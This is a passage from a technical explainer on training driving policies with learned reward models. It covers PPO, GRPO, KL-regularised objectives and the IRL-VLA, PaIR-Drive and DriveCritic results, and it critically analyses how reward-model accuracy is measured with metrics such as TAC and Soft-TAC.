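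The combined reward in the last row did best, but it oddly lets high scores elsewhere offset a traffic violation. It adds command following and legality to the weighted average, with a weight of 2 out of 16 each. A plan that runs a red light but is otherwise perfect scores 14/16, or 0.875, while EPDMS gives it zero. On NAVSIM, adding these two scores to the rule-based reward left one policy's PDMS unchanged and raised two others by 0.5 and 0.6 points.

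Chen and colleagues also used DriveReward to pick the best of four trajectories from a planner called AdaThinkDrive. This raised PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5, while perfect selection would have reached 93.0. The reward model picked faster plans but failed to reject enough of the dangerous ones. Progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, close to the 87.9 of perfect selection, but the collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision score from 95.2 to 94.1.

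### Waymo's Critic

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a learned evaluator called the Critic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as one of three systems built on a shared foundation model, alongside the Driver, which controls the car, and the Simulator. A large "teacher" version of the Critic analyses driving and generates signals that train smaller "student" versions, because running the teacher on hundreds of millions of miles would take too much compute.

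Waymo says it uses the Simulator and the Critic in a reinforcement-learning loop that rewards or penalizes the Driver for its actions. The Critic also flags poor driving in recordings from the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, and uses the Critic to check the result in simulation.

In 2026 Waymo added that the Critic covers safety, traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. It examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Waymo doesn't specify in either post what labels the teacher learned from or how often the teacher's assessments agree with human experts', so outsiders can't tell how much of the Critic's standard comes from people and how much from rules.

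## Optimising the imitation-trained policy against the learned reward

A reward model only produces scores. To change how the car drives, a training algorithm must use those scores to update the policy's parameters without destroying what the policy learned by imitation.

### One training iteration

Most systems repeat the same four steps:

1. For each scene in a batch, the current policy samples one or more plans.
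2. The reward model scores each plan.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the plan is than the policy's typical plan in that scene.
4. A gradient step makes plans with positive advantages more probable and plans with negative advantages less probable.

The simplest version of step 4 follows the gradient

$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

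where Â is the advantage of action a in state s. The algorithm differentiates only the policy. The reward model contributes just a number, so the same update works with a score from a network, a simulator or a person.

Raw scores would make this update very noisy. If every sampled merge scores between 0.7 and 0.9, the update pushes up the probability of each one, even the worst, because all the scores are positive. These pushes balance out over enough samples, since probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting a typical score first gives a usable direction from far fewer samples.

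### PPO's clipped update

Sampling and scoring plans takes time, so developers want several gradient steps from each batch. With the simple update, this often changes the policy far too much, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their method, PPO, looks at how much an action's probability has changed since the batch was sampled:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

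Here π_old is the policy that sampled the batch. PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. The table shows examples with ε = 0.2 for a good merge with an advantage of 0.97 and a bad one with an advantage of −1.62.

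| Merge | Ratio ρ | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, now more probable | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.16 | no further push |
| Good, now less probable | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.49 | push back up |
| Bad, now less probable | 0.5 | −0.81 | −1.30 | −1.30 | no further push |
| Bad, now more probable | 1.5 | −2.43 | −1.94 | −2.43 | push back down |

Once an action's probability has moved by a fifth in the right direction, moving it further in the same round does not improve PPO's objective. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, PPO still corrects it.

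To compute advantages, PPO usually trains a second network, V(s), to predict the return from each state. For a plan that receives a single score R, the advantage is R − V(s). For a rollout with a reward at each step, the usual choice is generalised advantage estimation, or GAE:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

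The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. As it increases, the estimate relies more on the rewards that actually followed and less on the value network's prediction for the next state.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the update on seven simulated robot tasks with hand-written rewards. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, while the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39. The best version with a KL penalty towards π_old instead of clipping reached 0.74.

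Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round but not in total, because π_old is updated every round. If each of ten rounds raises a plan's probability by 20%, the plan ends up about six times as likely as it was at the start. Keeping the policy close to what it learned by imitation therefore requires a separate term in the objective.

### GRPO's comparison within a scene

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. It keeps PPO's clipped update but saves memory by dropping the value network. Instead, the policy samples a group of G plans for the same scene, and the algorithm standardises their scores:

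$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy samples four merges and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6, so the differences from it are 0.3, 0.2, 0 and −0.5. Their squares average 0.095, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.97, +0.65, 0 and −1.62.

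The third merge gets no push because its score of 0.6, which might be decent, is only average for this group. The update depends entirely on such comparisons. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models from human judgements, developers therefore often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

Comparing plans within a scene also removes the arbitrary offsets between scenes that a learned reward can contain. If a reward model scores every plan in slow traffic 5 points too high, the group's mean also rises by 5, so subtracting the mean removes the error. This works only if each plan gets a single score and the whole group comes from one scene.

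Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences when the plans score nearly the same. If the four scores are 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the standard deviation is 0.007, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01 then affects the policy update almost as strongly as the difference between a good merge and a crash.

Yang and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which similar rewards make the advantages small and the policy learns little from the update. With this formula, that happens only when the scores are exactly equal, or so close that a small constant added to the denominator dominates. Exact ties are common with a rule-based score, which gives many ordinary plans full marks. A neural network rarely gives two plans exactly the same score, so small errors in a learned reward are more likely to become full-sized updates. One remedy in Yang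 and colleagues' survey is SCORP, which uses the variance of the rewards in a group to decide how that group affects the update.

A group of sampled plans also has to contain different manoeuvres. Imitation-trained policies tend to propose variations on the human's path, and if every plan in the group waits for the next gap in traffic, the policy can't learn from the reward to take the current one. The survey lists several ways to make the plans more varied, such as sampling some for each of several driving intentions.

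### Denoising steps as actions

PPO and GRPO both need the probability of the sampled plan. A policy that chooses from a list or writes out a trajectory token by token provides that probability directly, but a diffusion planner does not, because countless noise sequences could lead to the same final plan.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, avoid this problem by treating each refinement step as an action, as Gen-Drive does. A plan starts as pure noise x_T and becomes the finished trajectory x_0 after T steps. At each step, the network predicts a mean, and the algorithm draws the next version of the trajectory from a normal distribution around it:

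$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The log-probability of the whole sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{sequence}) = \log \pi_\theta(x_{T-1} \mid x_T) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid x_1)$$

Apart from a constant, each term is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖² / 2σ_t², where ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖ is the distance between the version drawn and the predicted mean. Training moves the mean at every step towards the version drawn at that step if the finished plan scores above its group's average, and away from it if the plan scores below.

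All the steps share one advantage, although the first few mostly shape noise. Li, Xiong and colleagues therefore multiply the contribution of step t, counted back from the last step, by γ^(t−1), so the noisiest steps get the least weight. At γ = 0.6, the last step has a weight of 1 and the fifth from last has a weight of 0.13. This setting gave their best PDMS, 89.6, compared with 88.5 when all steps had equal weight.

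The steps also need enough randomness to produce different plans, so the noise has a lower limit. A limit of 0.02 gave the score of 89.6, and doubling it to 0.04 reduced the score to 87.8.

ReCogDrive uses reinforcement learning to optimise its policy against the rule-based PDMS that NAVSIM's simulator computes for each plan, rather than a learned reward model. This raised the policy's PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6. The same update also works with a learned score, and IRL-VLA later used it that way.

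### Staying close to the reference policy

To limit the total change from imitation, many systems subtract a KL penalty from the reward. For a given scene, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

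where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

with Z chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. To see why, replace R(τ) in the objective with β log(Z π*(τ) / π_ref(τ)), which is the same equation rearranged. The terms in π_ref cancel, and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*.

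The new probability of each plan is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β). If the reference policy gives every plan the same probability and β is 1, this is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning.

The table applies the solution to the three merges from the slip road.

| | A, behind the lorry | B, squeezes in | C, hangs back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
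| Reference probability | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| New probability, β = 1 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| New probability, β = 0.2 | 84% | 0.4% | 15% |
| New probability, β = 0.05 | 99% | almost 0 | 1% |

As β decreases, the policy goes from staying close to imitation to depending almost entirely on the reward. The formula also gives the extra reward an unusual plan needs to become as likely as a common one. Suppose the reference policy is a thousand times less likely to drive along the hard shoulder than to choose A. The hard shoulder becomes as likely as A only if its reward is higher by β log 1000, or 6.9β. At β = 0.2 the required difference is 1.4, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.05 it is 0.35, and a badly mistaken reward model could produce a difference that large.

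The penalty depends on how improbable a plan is under the reference policy, not on how dangerous it is, so moving a merge 30 centimetres closer to the van may add very little to the penalty. The optimised policy also cannot adopt a plan to which the reference policy assigns zero probability, however high its reward.

The same solution explains how direct preference optimisation works without a reward model. Rearranged, it says that R(τ) equals β log(π*(τ) / π_ref(τ)) plus β log Z. In a comparison between A and B, the Z terms cancel, and the Bradley-Terry model turns into a loss on the policy alone:

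$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

when the judge preferred A. This is the loss that Yang and colleagues give for the method.

In practice, training only moves the policy towards π*, because it stops after a limited number of steps and relies on estimates from samples. Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO normally puts it in the loss.

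### What an added imitation loss does

Some systems add an imitation loss during reinforcement learning, in place of the KL penalty or alongside it. The effect of this loss depends on which trajectories the policy imitates.

ReCogDrive's imitation term minimises −log π_θ on plans sampled from the reference policy. This is equivalent to minimising KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the usual KL penalty with the two policies swapped. The order matters if the policy stops using a manoeuvre. In the merge example, a policy that always chose A would have an ordinary KL divergence of only log(1/0.6), or 0.51, from the reference. With the order swapped, the divergence grows without limit as the probability of hanging back approaches zero. ReCogDrive's term therefore helps to preserve the variety of the original plans.

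An imitation loss on human recordings provides information that the reference policy may lack. If the reference learned a scene badly, the loss still trains the policy to match what the driver did. It does this even when the reward favours something better, so the two training signals can conflict.

The weight of the term can decide whether reinforcement learning helps. Li, Xiong and colleagues tried three weights, starting from a policy with a PDMS of 86.8. A weight of 0.01 raised the score to 89.6, and 0.1 raised it to 88.6. A weight of 0.001 lowered it to 85.9, and they describe this run as a collapse. All three runs used the benchmark's own formula as the reward, so an inaccurate reward model can't explain the drop.

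### IRL-VLA from start to finish

Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the car supplier Bosch, put all of these pieces together in IRL-VLA.

In the imitation stage, the policy learns from NAVSIM's recorded human trajectories. A vision-language model turns the camera images into high-level driving guidance, and a second module builds a bird's-eye map of the lanes and other road users. A diffusion planner uses both to refine a set of noisy starting trajectories. The training loss has one term for the distance to the human's path and another for identifying which refined trajectory should match it.

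The second stage trains the reward model. Jiang and colleagues collect three kinds of trajectory so that it also learns from bad driving:

- the unfinished trajectories from every denoising step of the policy;
- typical human trajectories, which they obtain by sorting the recordings into between 32 and 8,192 clusters;
- trajectories that start from altered positions of the car.

NAVSIM's simulator scores each trajectory. The reward model turns the camera images into a bird's-eye map, collects the features at each point along the trajectory, and passes them to a small network for each of eight EPDMS sub-scores. Jiang and colleagues leave out the ninth, extended comfort, because it requires two simulations per scene.

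This stage is ordinary supervised learning on the simulator's scores, despite the system's name. It uses a squared-error loss for progress, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and classification losses for the sub-scores with two or three possible values.

Jiang and colleagues describe the final reward as a weighted sum of the eight predictions, with the weights taken from EPDMS. But EPDMS uses the collision score and three other penalties as multipliers, and defines no weights for them. If the implementation does add all eight predictions, a plan that hits the van loses only part of its reward, and extra progress can make up for some of the loss.

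In the last stage, the policy samples a set of plans and the reward model scores them. Each denoising step counts as an action. A value network and GAE turn the scores into advantages, which the algorithm standardises across the set, as GRPO does. The loss also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy and the original imitation loss on human trajectories.

Jiang and colleagues say they use PPO with ε = 0.2 because it is stable when a learned reward contains errors. However, the loss they print has no probability ratio or clipping, and its KL term has the wrong sign, so minimising the loss would push the policy away from the reference. These may be mistakes in the write-up rather than the code, but they leave the exact update unclear.

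The results are for the real camera images of *navhard*, without the artificial views of its second stage.

| Version | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 97.1 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| RL, imitation weight 1.0 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| RL, imitation weight 0.5 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
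| RL, imitation weight 0.1 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 73.4 |

Only one of the three imitation weights, 0.5, produced a better total than imitation alone, and the gain was half a point. Changes to the policy's architecture had a larger effect. Adding the vision-language guidance and the diffusion planner raised EPDMS from 70.0 to 74.4 before any reinforcement learning.

### What half a point can show

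The total gain is small because two large changes nearly cancel. At the best weight, progress rose by 12.3 points. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16, so this rise adds 3.8 points to the weighted average, while slightly lower scores for time to collision, lane keeping and comfort subtract about one point. But the penalties got worse. The no-collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9, nearly doubling its distance from a perfect score, and the car left the road more often. EPDMS multiplies the weighted average by these penalties, which cancels most of the remaining gain.

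Putting the published average sub-scores into the EPDMS formula gives about 81.4 before reinforcement learning and 81.7 after it. The gain is similarly small, but both figures are about 7 points above the published totals. Averaging over scenes cannot explain this gap, because these sub-scores would give a total of at least 80 however the faults were distributed. The published totals and sub-scores may have been calculated with different rules for violations that the human driver also committed.

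Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the paper doesn't show how much the total varies by chance. The 74.9 is also the best of three results on the scenes used for the final comparison, and the three average 74.1, slightly below the pretrained policy's score. If reinforcement learning made no difference on average and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of three runs would still beat the pretrained policy by about half a point on average.

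The number of test scenes matters too. Jiang and colleagues report 136, but Li, Xiong and colleagues give the same number for the much larger *navtest*, so it may count recordings rather than test cases. If there were only 136 cases, one case going from zero to full marks would change the score by more than half a point. Yang and colleagues similarly complain that many methods now score so close together on NAVSIM in general that the differences are hard to tell from random variation.

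The paper gives better evidence that reinforcement learning changed how the policy drives. In all three runs, progress rose by more than 12 points, while the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and extended comfort fell. The runs used different weights, so they are not true repeats, but chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern three times. With this learned reward, the policy drove further but less safely, so a developer who cared mainly about collisions would have kept the pretrained policy.

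The cause is harder to identify. The reward model may miss some collisions, the reward may allow progress to offset them, or the optimisation may have gone too far. Jiang and colleagues report neither the reward model's accuracy nor a run with the simulator's score as the reward, either of which would narrow down the cause. ReCogDrive used a similar update with the simulator's score, and its drivable-area score rose from 95.1 to 97.8 while its no-collision score barely changed. The learned reward is therefore a plausible cause, but the two systems differ in many other ways. The DriveReward experiments included both kinds of reward, and the learned one produced about half the gain of the formula on NAVSIM.

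### Training imitation and reinforcement in parallel

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to running imitation and reinforcement learning in sequence. They argue that reinforcement learning can drift away from good driving and end up worse than the imitation policy, as two of the three IRL-VLA runs did, and that the imitation policy limits how good the fine-tuned policy can become, since fine-tuning starts from whatever the imitation policy tends to propose. They also object to alternating between the two kinds of training, because both still change the same network and may pull it in different directions.

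Their system, PaIR-Drive, gives each kind of training its own branch. The imitation branch learns to reproduce the human's trajectory. The reinforcement branch starts from the human's trajectory during training and looks for better ones:

1. A network predicts how to shift the trajectory for each of several intentions, such as going left, going right, speeding up or slowing down.
2. It repeats this at later points along the trajectory, so the options branch out like a tree, and keeps only the more promising ones.
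3. NAVSIM's simulator scores the resulting trajectories, and GRPO updates the branch using groups of 15.

When the car drives, no human trajectory is available, so the reinforcement branch starts from the imitation branch's plan. A learned reward model then scores the options and picks one. The labels are all rule-based. The simulator supplies the training reward. The reward model is a fast substitute for the simulator and is not used to train the policy.

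The reinforcement branch does not train on a particular imitation policy, so developers can attach it to a different one without retraining. Lian and colleagues tried it with two existing planners, Transfuser and DiffusionDrive.

| Planner and training | PDMS | EPDMS | Comfort (PDMS) | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, imitation only | 84.0 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 87.7 |
| Transfuser, GRPO after imitation | 87.9 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 89.3 |
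| Transfuser, parallel branches | 89.7 | 86.6 | 93.1 | 74.2 |
| DiffusionDrive, imitation only | 88.1 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| DiffusionDrive, parallel branches | 91.2 | 87.9 | 94.1 | 74.0 |

The parallel version of Transfuser beat the sequential one by 1.8 points of PDMS and 2.8 of EPDMS, but its driving was considerably less comfortable. The reinforcement branch can also start from the recorded human path at test time. On scenes where the human driver's EPDMS was below 80, it raised the average from 50.0 to 60.8, mainly by keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights more often. Lian and colleagues regard this as correcting bad human driving. They are probably right where the driver ran a red light, but some departures from the lane centre are sensible, and a rule-based score can't always distinguish these from bad driving.

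These results support PaIR-Drive as a whole more than the argument against training in sequence, because PaIR-Drive also samples its plans differently from the sequential version, and its sampler has a large effect. In a test that allowed the best of six plans, the parallel design based on Transfuser scored 93.3 on PDMS and 88.5 on EPDMS. When it predicted the same kind of shifts without the tree, it scored 88.8 on PDMS and 81.6 on EPDMS, below the sequential version's EPDMS of 83.8.

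The reward model that picks the final plan also complicates the comparison. Adding it to DiffusionDrive without reinforcement learning raised PDMS from 88.1 to 90.2, about two-thirds of the gain in the table. Lian and colleagues conclude that selection is not the decisive factor, because PaIR-Drive with the reward model reached 94.0. But in their main results they report that score as a best-of-six result, separately from the ordinary 91.2, so comparing it with 90.2 may not be fair. Their objection could be tested more fairly by giving a policy trained in sequence the same tree of options and the same reward model to choose among them.

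## Measuring how accurate a reward model is

Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the IRL-VLA reward model's predictions were right, so their results don't show whether it missed collisions. Checking this requires trajectories that the model was not trained on, labels for them, and a measure of how closely the model's predictions match those labels. This can only measure agreement with the labels, whether they come from a formula or a human expert.

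### Rare failures and base rates

The obvious way to measure a model that predicts sub-scores is by its accuracy on each one, such as DriveReward's 80.6 percent on collisions. Accuracy counts a missed crash and a false alarm as equally bad, and whether 80.6 percent is good depends on how common crashes are.

A hypothetical reward model is right 80 percent of the time on both safe and unsafe trajectories. A policy samples 10,000 trajectories, and 2 percent of them are unsafe.

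| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,120 | 7,880 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 2,120 flagged trajectories, or about 7.5 percent, are unsafe. The model also labels 40 of the 200 unsafe trajectories as safe. In reinforcement learning, the false alarms would discourage a lot of good driving, and the misses would reward dangerous driving. A model that labeled every trajectory safe would be 98 percent accurate but miss all 200 unsafe ones.

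Recall (the share of unsafe trajectories that the model catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct) are more useful here. To reach 50 percent precision at the same recall, the model would have to correctly classify 98.4 percent of the safe trajectories.

Precision also changes as the policy changes. If training raised the share of unsafe trajectories to 20 percent, half the flags would be correct, even though the reward model had not improved. But 5.9 percent of the trajectories it did not flag would be unsafe, up from 0.5 percent.

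### Agreement on held-out pairs

The usual accuracy measure for a reward model trained on preference pairs is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the judge's choice higher. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Every pair counts equally, so misranking two similar merges lowers accuracy as much as ranking a crash above a safe stop.

The result also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Almost any evaluator does well if each pair contains a sensible merge and a crash. *DriveCritic* uses pairs that are hard to judge. It reports that the trained human drivers in NAVSIM average only 0.90 on EPDMS in the test scenes, losing points mainly on progress, lane keeping and extended comfort. In the scenes it examined with low scores for progress or lane keeping, the driver often had a good reason, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle.

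They then searched NAVSIM for such scenes and paired the human's trajectory with one from a fixed vocabulary.

| Type of pair | Human trajectory | Vocabulary trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Lane against progress | fails lane keeping, progress at least 0.88 | keeps its lane, progress lower by at least 0.2 |
| Lane against progress, mirrored | keeps its lane, progress at most 0.75 | fails lane keeping, progress higher by at least 0.2 |
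| Progress only | progress at most 0.75 | progress higher by at least 0.2 |

All the other sub-scores are perfect. The mirrored pairs keep an evaluator from succeeding by always choosing the trajectory that leaves the lane centre. The dataset has 4,564 training pairs and 1,166 test pairs.

Working alone from a written guideline, the paper's main author labelled every test pair and discarded those that were too ambiguous. The author chose the human trajectory in 91.7 percent of the lane pairs and 60.4 percent of the progress-only pairs. For the training set, the developers marked the human trajectory as better in the lane pairs, and GPT-5 labelled the progress-only pairs using instructions drawn from the guideline, so the training labels are not human judgements.

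### How DriveCritic was trained and what its accuracy means

DriveCritic starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. It receives views from three forward-facing cameras, a bird's-eye map with each trajectory, the car's motion and navigation command, and the progress and lane-keeping scores. It writes out its reasoning, then picks one of the two trajectories.

The model first learned to imitate 1,100 explanations that GPT-5 had written with access to the correct answers. Reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then rewarded correct choices in the required format. Imitation alone reached 64.5 percent agreement with the test labels, and reinforcement learning alone reached 46.4 percent.

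| Evaluator | Agreement with the test labels |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no further training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human trajectory | 78.2% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's label counts and is not one of its baselines. The author chose the human trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. Each pair is in random order, so the order doesn't reveal to DriveCritic which trajectory is the human's. But the training labels for the lane pairs always favour the human trajectory, so the model could have learned to recognise human-looking paths instead of assessing the situation. Pairs of two non-human trajectories would be a better test of its judgement.

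EPDMS scores low largely because of how the developers chose the pairs. In the progress-only pairs, it always ranks the faster trajectory higher, so its ranking matches the author's 39.6 percent of the time. In the lane pairs, progress has a weight of 5 and lane keeping a weight of 2, so EPDMS ranks the trajectory that keeps its lane higher unless the other makes at least 0.4 more progress. The test shows that EPDMS ranks trajectories badly in these situations, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary driving. It also doesn't show whether DriveCritic can recognise a collision, because no pair contains one.

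GPT-5 did much better when given the instructions it had used for labelling, reaching 82 percent on the verified labels. That figure may cover only the progress-only pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 55.2 percent. Still, it suggests that GPT-5 did worse without those instructions mainly because it hadn't been given the standard to apply.

DriveCritic's answers also depend on the order in which the two trajectories are presented. When the developers swapped them, it changed its choice in 18.2 percent of pairs. It can be right in only one order for each of those pairs, so it was right in both orders for about 67 percent of all pairs.

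The paper lists the single annotator as a limitation and gives no measure of how often a second expert would agree. It also suggests using DriveCritic to train planners, but doesn't test this.

### Rank correlation

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, apply it to preference pairs with a measure called TAC:

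$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the human rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the human's labels. TAC ranges from −1 to 1.

If there are no ties, TAC is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so DriveCritic's 76.0 percent would be a TAC of 0.52. The difference between TAC and the agreement rate matters for rewards that often give equal scores. If a rule-based score agrees with an expert on 60 pairs, disagrees on 10 and ties on 30, its agreement rate is 86 percent without the ties and 60 percent with the ties counted as errors, while its TAC is 50/√(100 × 70), or 0.60.

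Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people design rewards by asking 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The participants tried to match one researcher's preferences over pairs of video clips. Six of them saw TAC as they worked, and their resulting policies landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The groups were so small that one participant could move a group's average by up to 20 percentage points.

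In the same study, a reward's TAC only loosely predicted how often its policies succeeded. Policies trained on the game's default reward landed on the pad every time, even though that reward had a TAC of only 0.62. One participant's reward had a slightly higher TAC, 0.68, but the policies trained on it never landed on the pad. Ten rewards trained on the researcher's preferences had TACs between 0.81 and 0.88, and their policies landed on the pad 70 percent of the time on average.

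### Calibration

Agreement and rank correlation ignore the size of the score gaps. The Bradley-Terry model turns each gap into a probability, which developers can check against judges' choices. When a calibrated reward model predicts a 75 percent chance that a judge will choose A, judges choose A about 75 percent of the time. If they choose A only 60 percent of the time, the model's score gaps are too large.

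Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it affects a policy trained on the scores. With a KL penalty, it has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient β, so the policy moves further from the reference policy.

Calibration is not enough by itself. In the base-rate example, a model that gave every trajectory a 2 percent chance of being unsafe would be perfectly calibrated but would score a crash the same as a careful merge. Calibration is also hard to check on a dataset like DriveCritic's, because the annotator removed the ambiguous pairs, where a good model's predictions should be close to 50 percent.

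### Training directly for agreement with Soft-TAC

Gradient descent can't optimise TAC directly, because a small change in the reward usually leaves every ranking as it was. Muslimani and colleagues replace the count of correct pairs with a smooth function:

$$L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

G₁ and G₂ are the two trajectories' returns under the learned reward, y is 1 or −1 depending on which trajectory the human chose, and α controls how sharply the function rises. The method is called Soft-TAC.

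It differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly on labels that contradict the model's prediction. The table gives the size of the gradient from one such label, with α = 1.

| Gap in the wrong direction | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

When a reward model is trained with Soft-TAC, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect. This helps if the label is a mistake, but if the label is correct and the model is badly wrong about a dangerous manoeuvre, training does little to fix the error.

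Muslimani and colleagues prove that noisy labels don't change the best reward under this loss. The proof assumes that some available reward fits all the clean labels and that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. It also lets α grow without limit, but the experiments use α = 1.

This tolerance for noise worsens calibration. When judges split three to one, cross-entropy is lowest at a gap that reflects the split. Soft-TAC always improves as the gap grows, which amounts to treating the fourth judge's answer as an error.

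In two simulated robot tasks with human ratings as labels, the difference between the Soft-TAC and cross-entropy losses was not statistically clear. In the hopping task, the average returns were 1,011 for Soft-TAC and 991 for cross-entropy, both far below the 2,540 for the true reward.

### Gran Turismo 7

Muslimani and colleagues also used Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. For fast driving, they recorded 56 solo runs by the game's built-in drivers on the Sarthe track and ranked them by lap time, which gave 1,429 pairs labelled without human judgement. Training adjusted only the reward's weight on progress along the track. They then trained a new policy on each reward, and each policy drove all 552 cars in the game.

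To test transfer, they kept the weight learned on Sarthe, a fast track with long straights, and trained new policies with it on Maggiore, which has more complex corners.

| Reward | Progress weight | TAC | Lap time, Sarthe | Lap time, Maggiore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7 | 0.97 | 270.7 s | 135.9 s |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 s | 137.4 s |
| Default | 1.0 | – | 276.0 s | 136.3 s |

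On Sarthe, both learned rewards ranked about 98 percent of pairs correctly, but their policies' lap times differed by seven seconds. This is probably because the progress weight sets how much speed counts relative to the rest of the reward, and these pairs provide little information about that balance.

Muslimani and colleagues report that Soft-TAC beat cross-entropy by 1.4 seconds on Maggiore, although the averages in their table differ by 1.5 seconds. This is a limited form of transfer, because progress along the track means the same thing everywhere and only its weight carried over. A neural network that scores camera images can fail in many more ways in a new place. Unlike road traffic, a racing game also has no pedestrians, junctions or traffic laws, and lap time is a complete measure of success.

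A second experiment did use human judgements. Experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. Training adjusted the weights on overtaking and collisions. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive policies averaged 24 collisions per race and the timid ones averaged one. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers chose the training checkpoints that best showed the intended style.

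The timid rewards had a TAC of about −0.27, so they ranked most of the experts' pairs the wrong way round. This is probably because the weights couldn't be negative, which meant the reward could stop encouraging overtaking but not penalise it. The policies were still timid, so low agreement doesn't always lead to the wrong behaviour.

### Distances between reward functions

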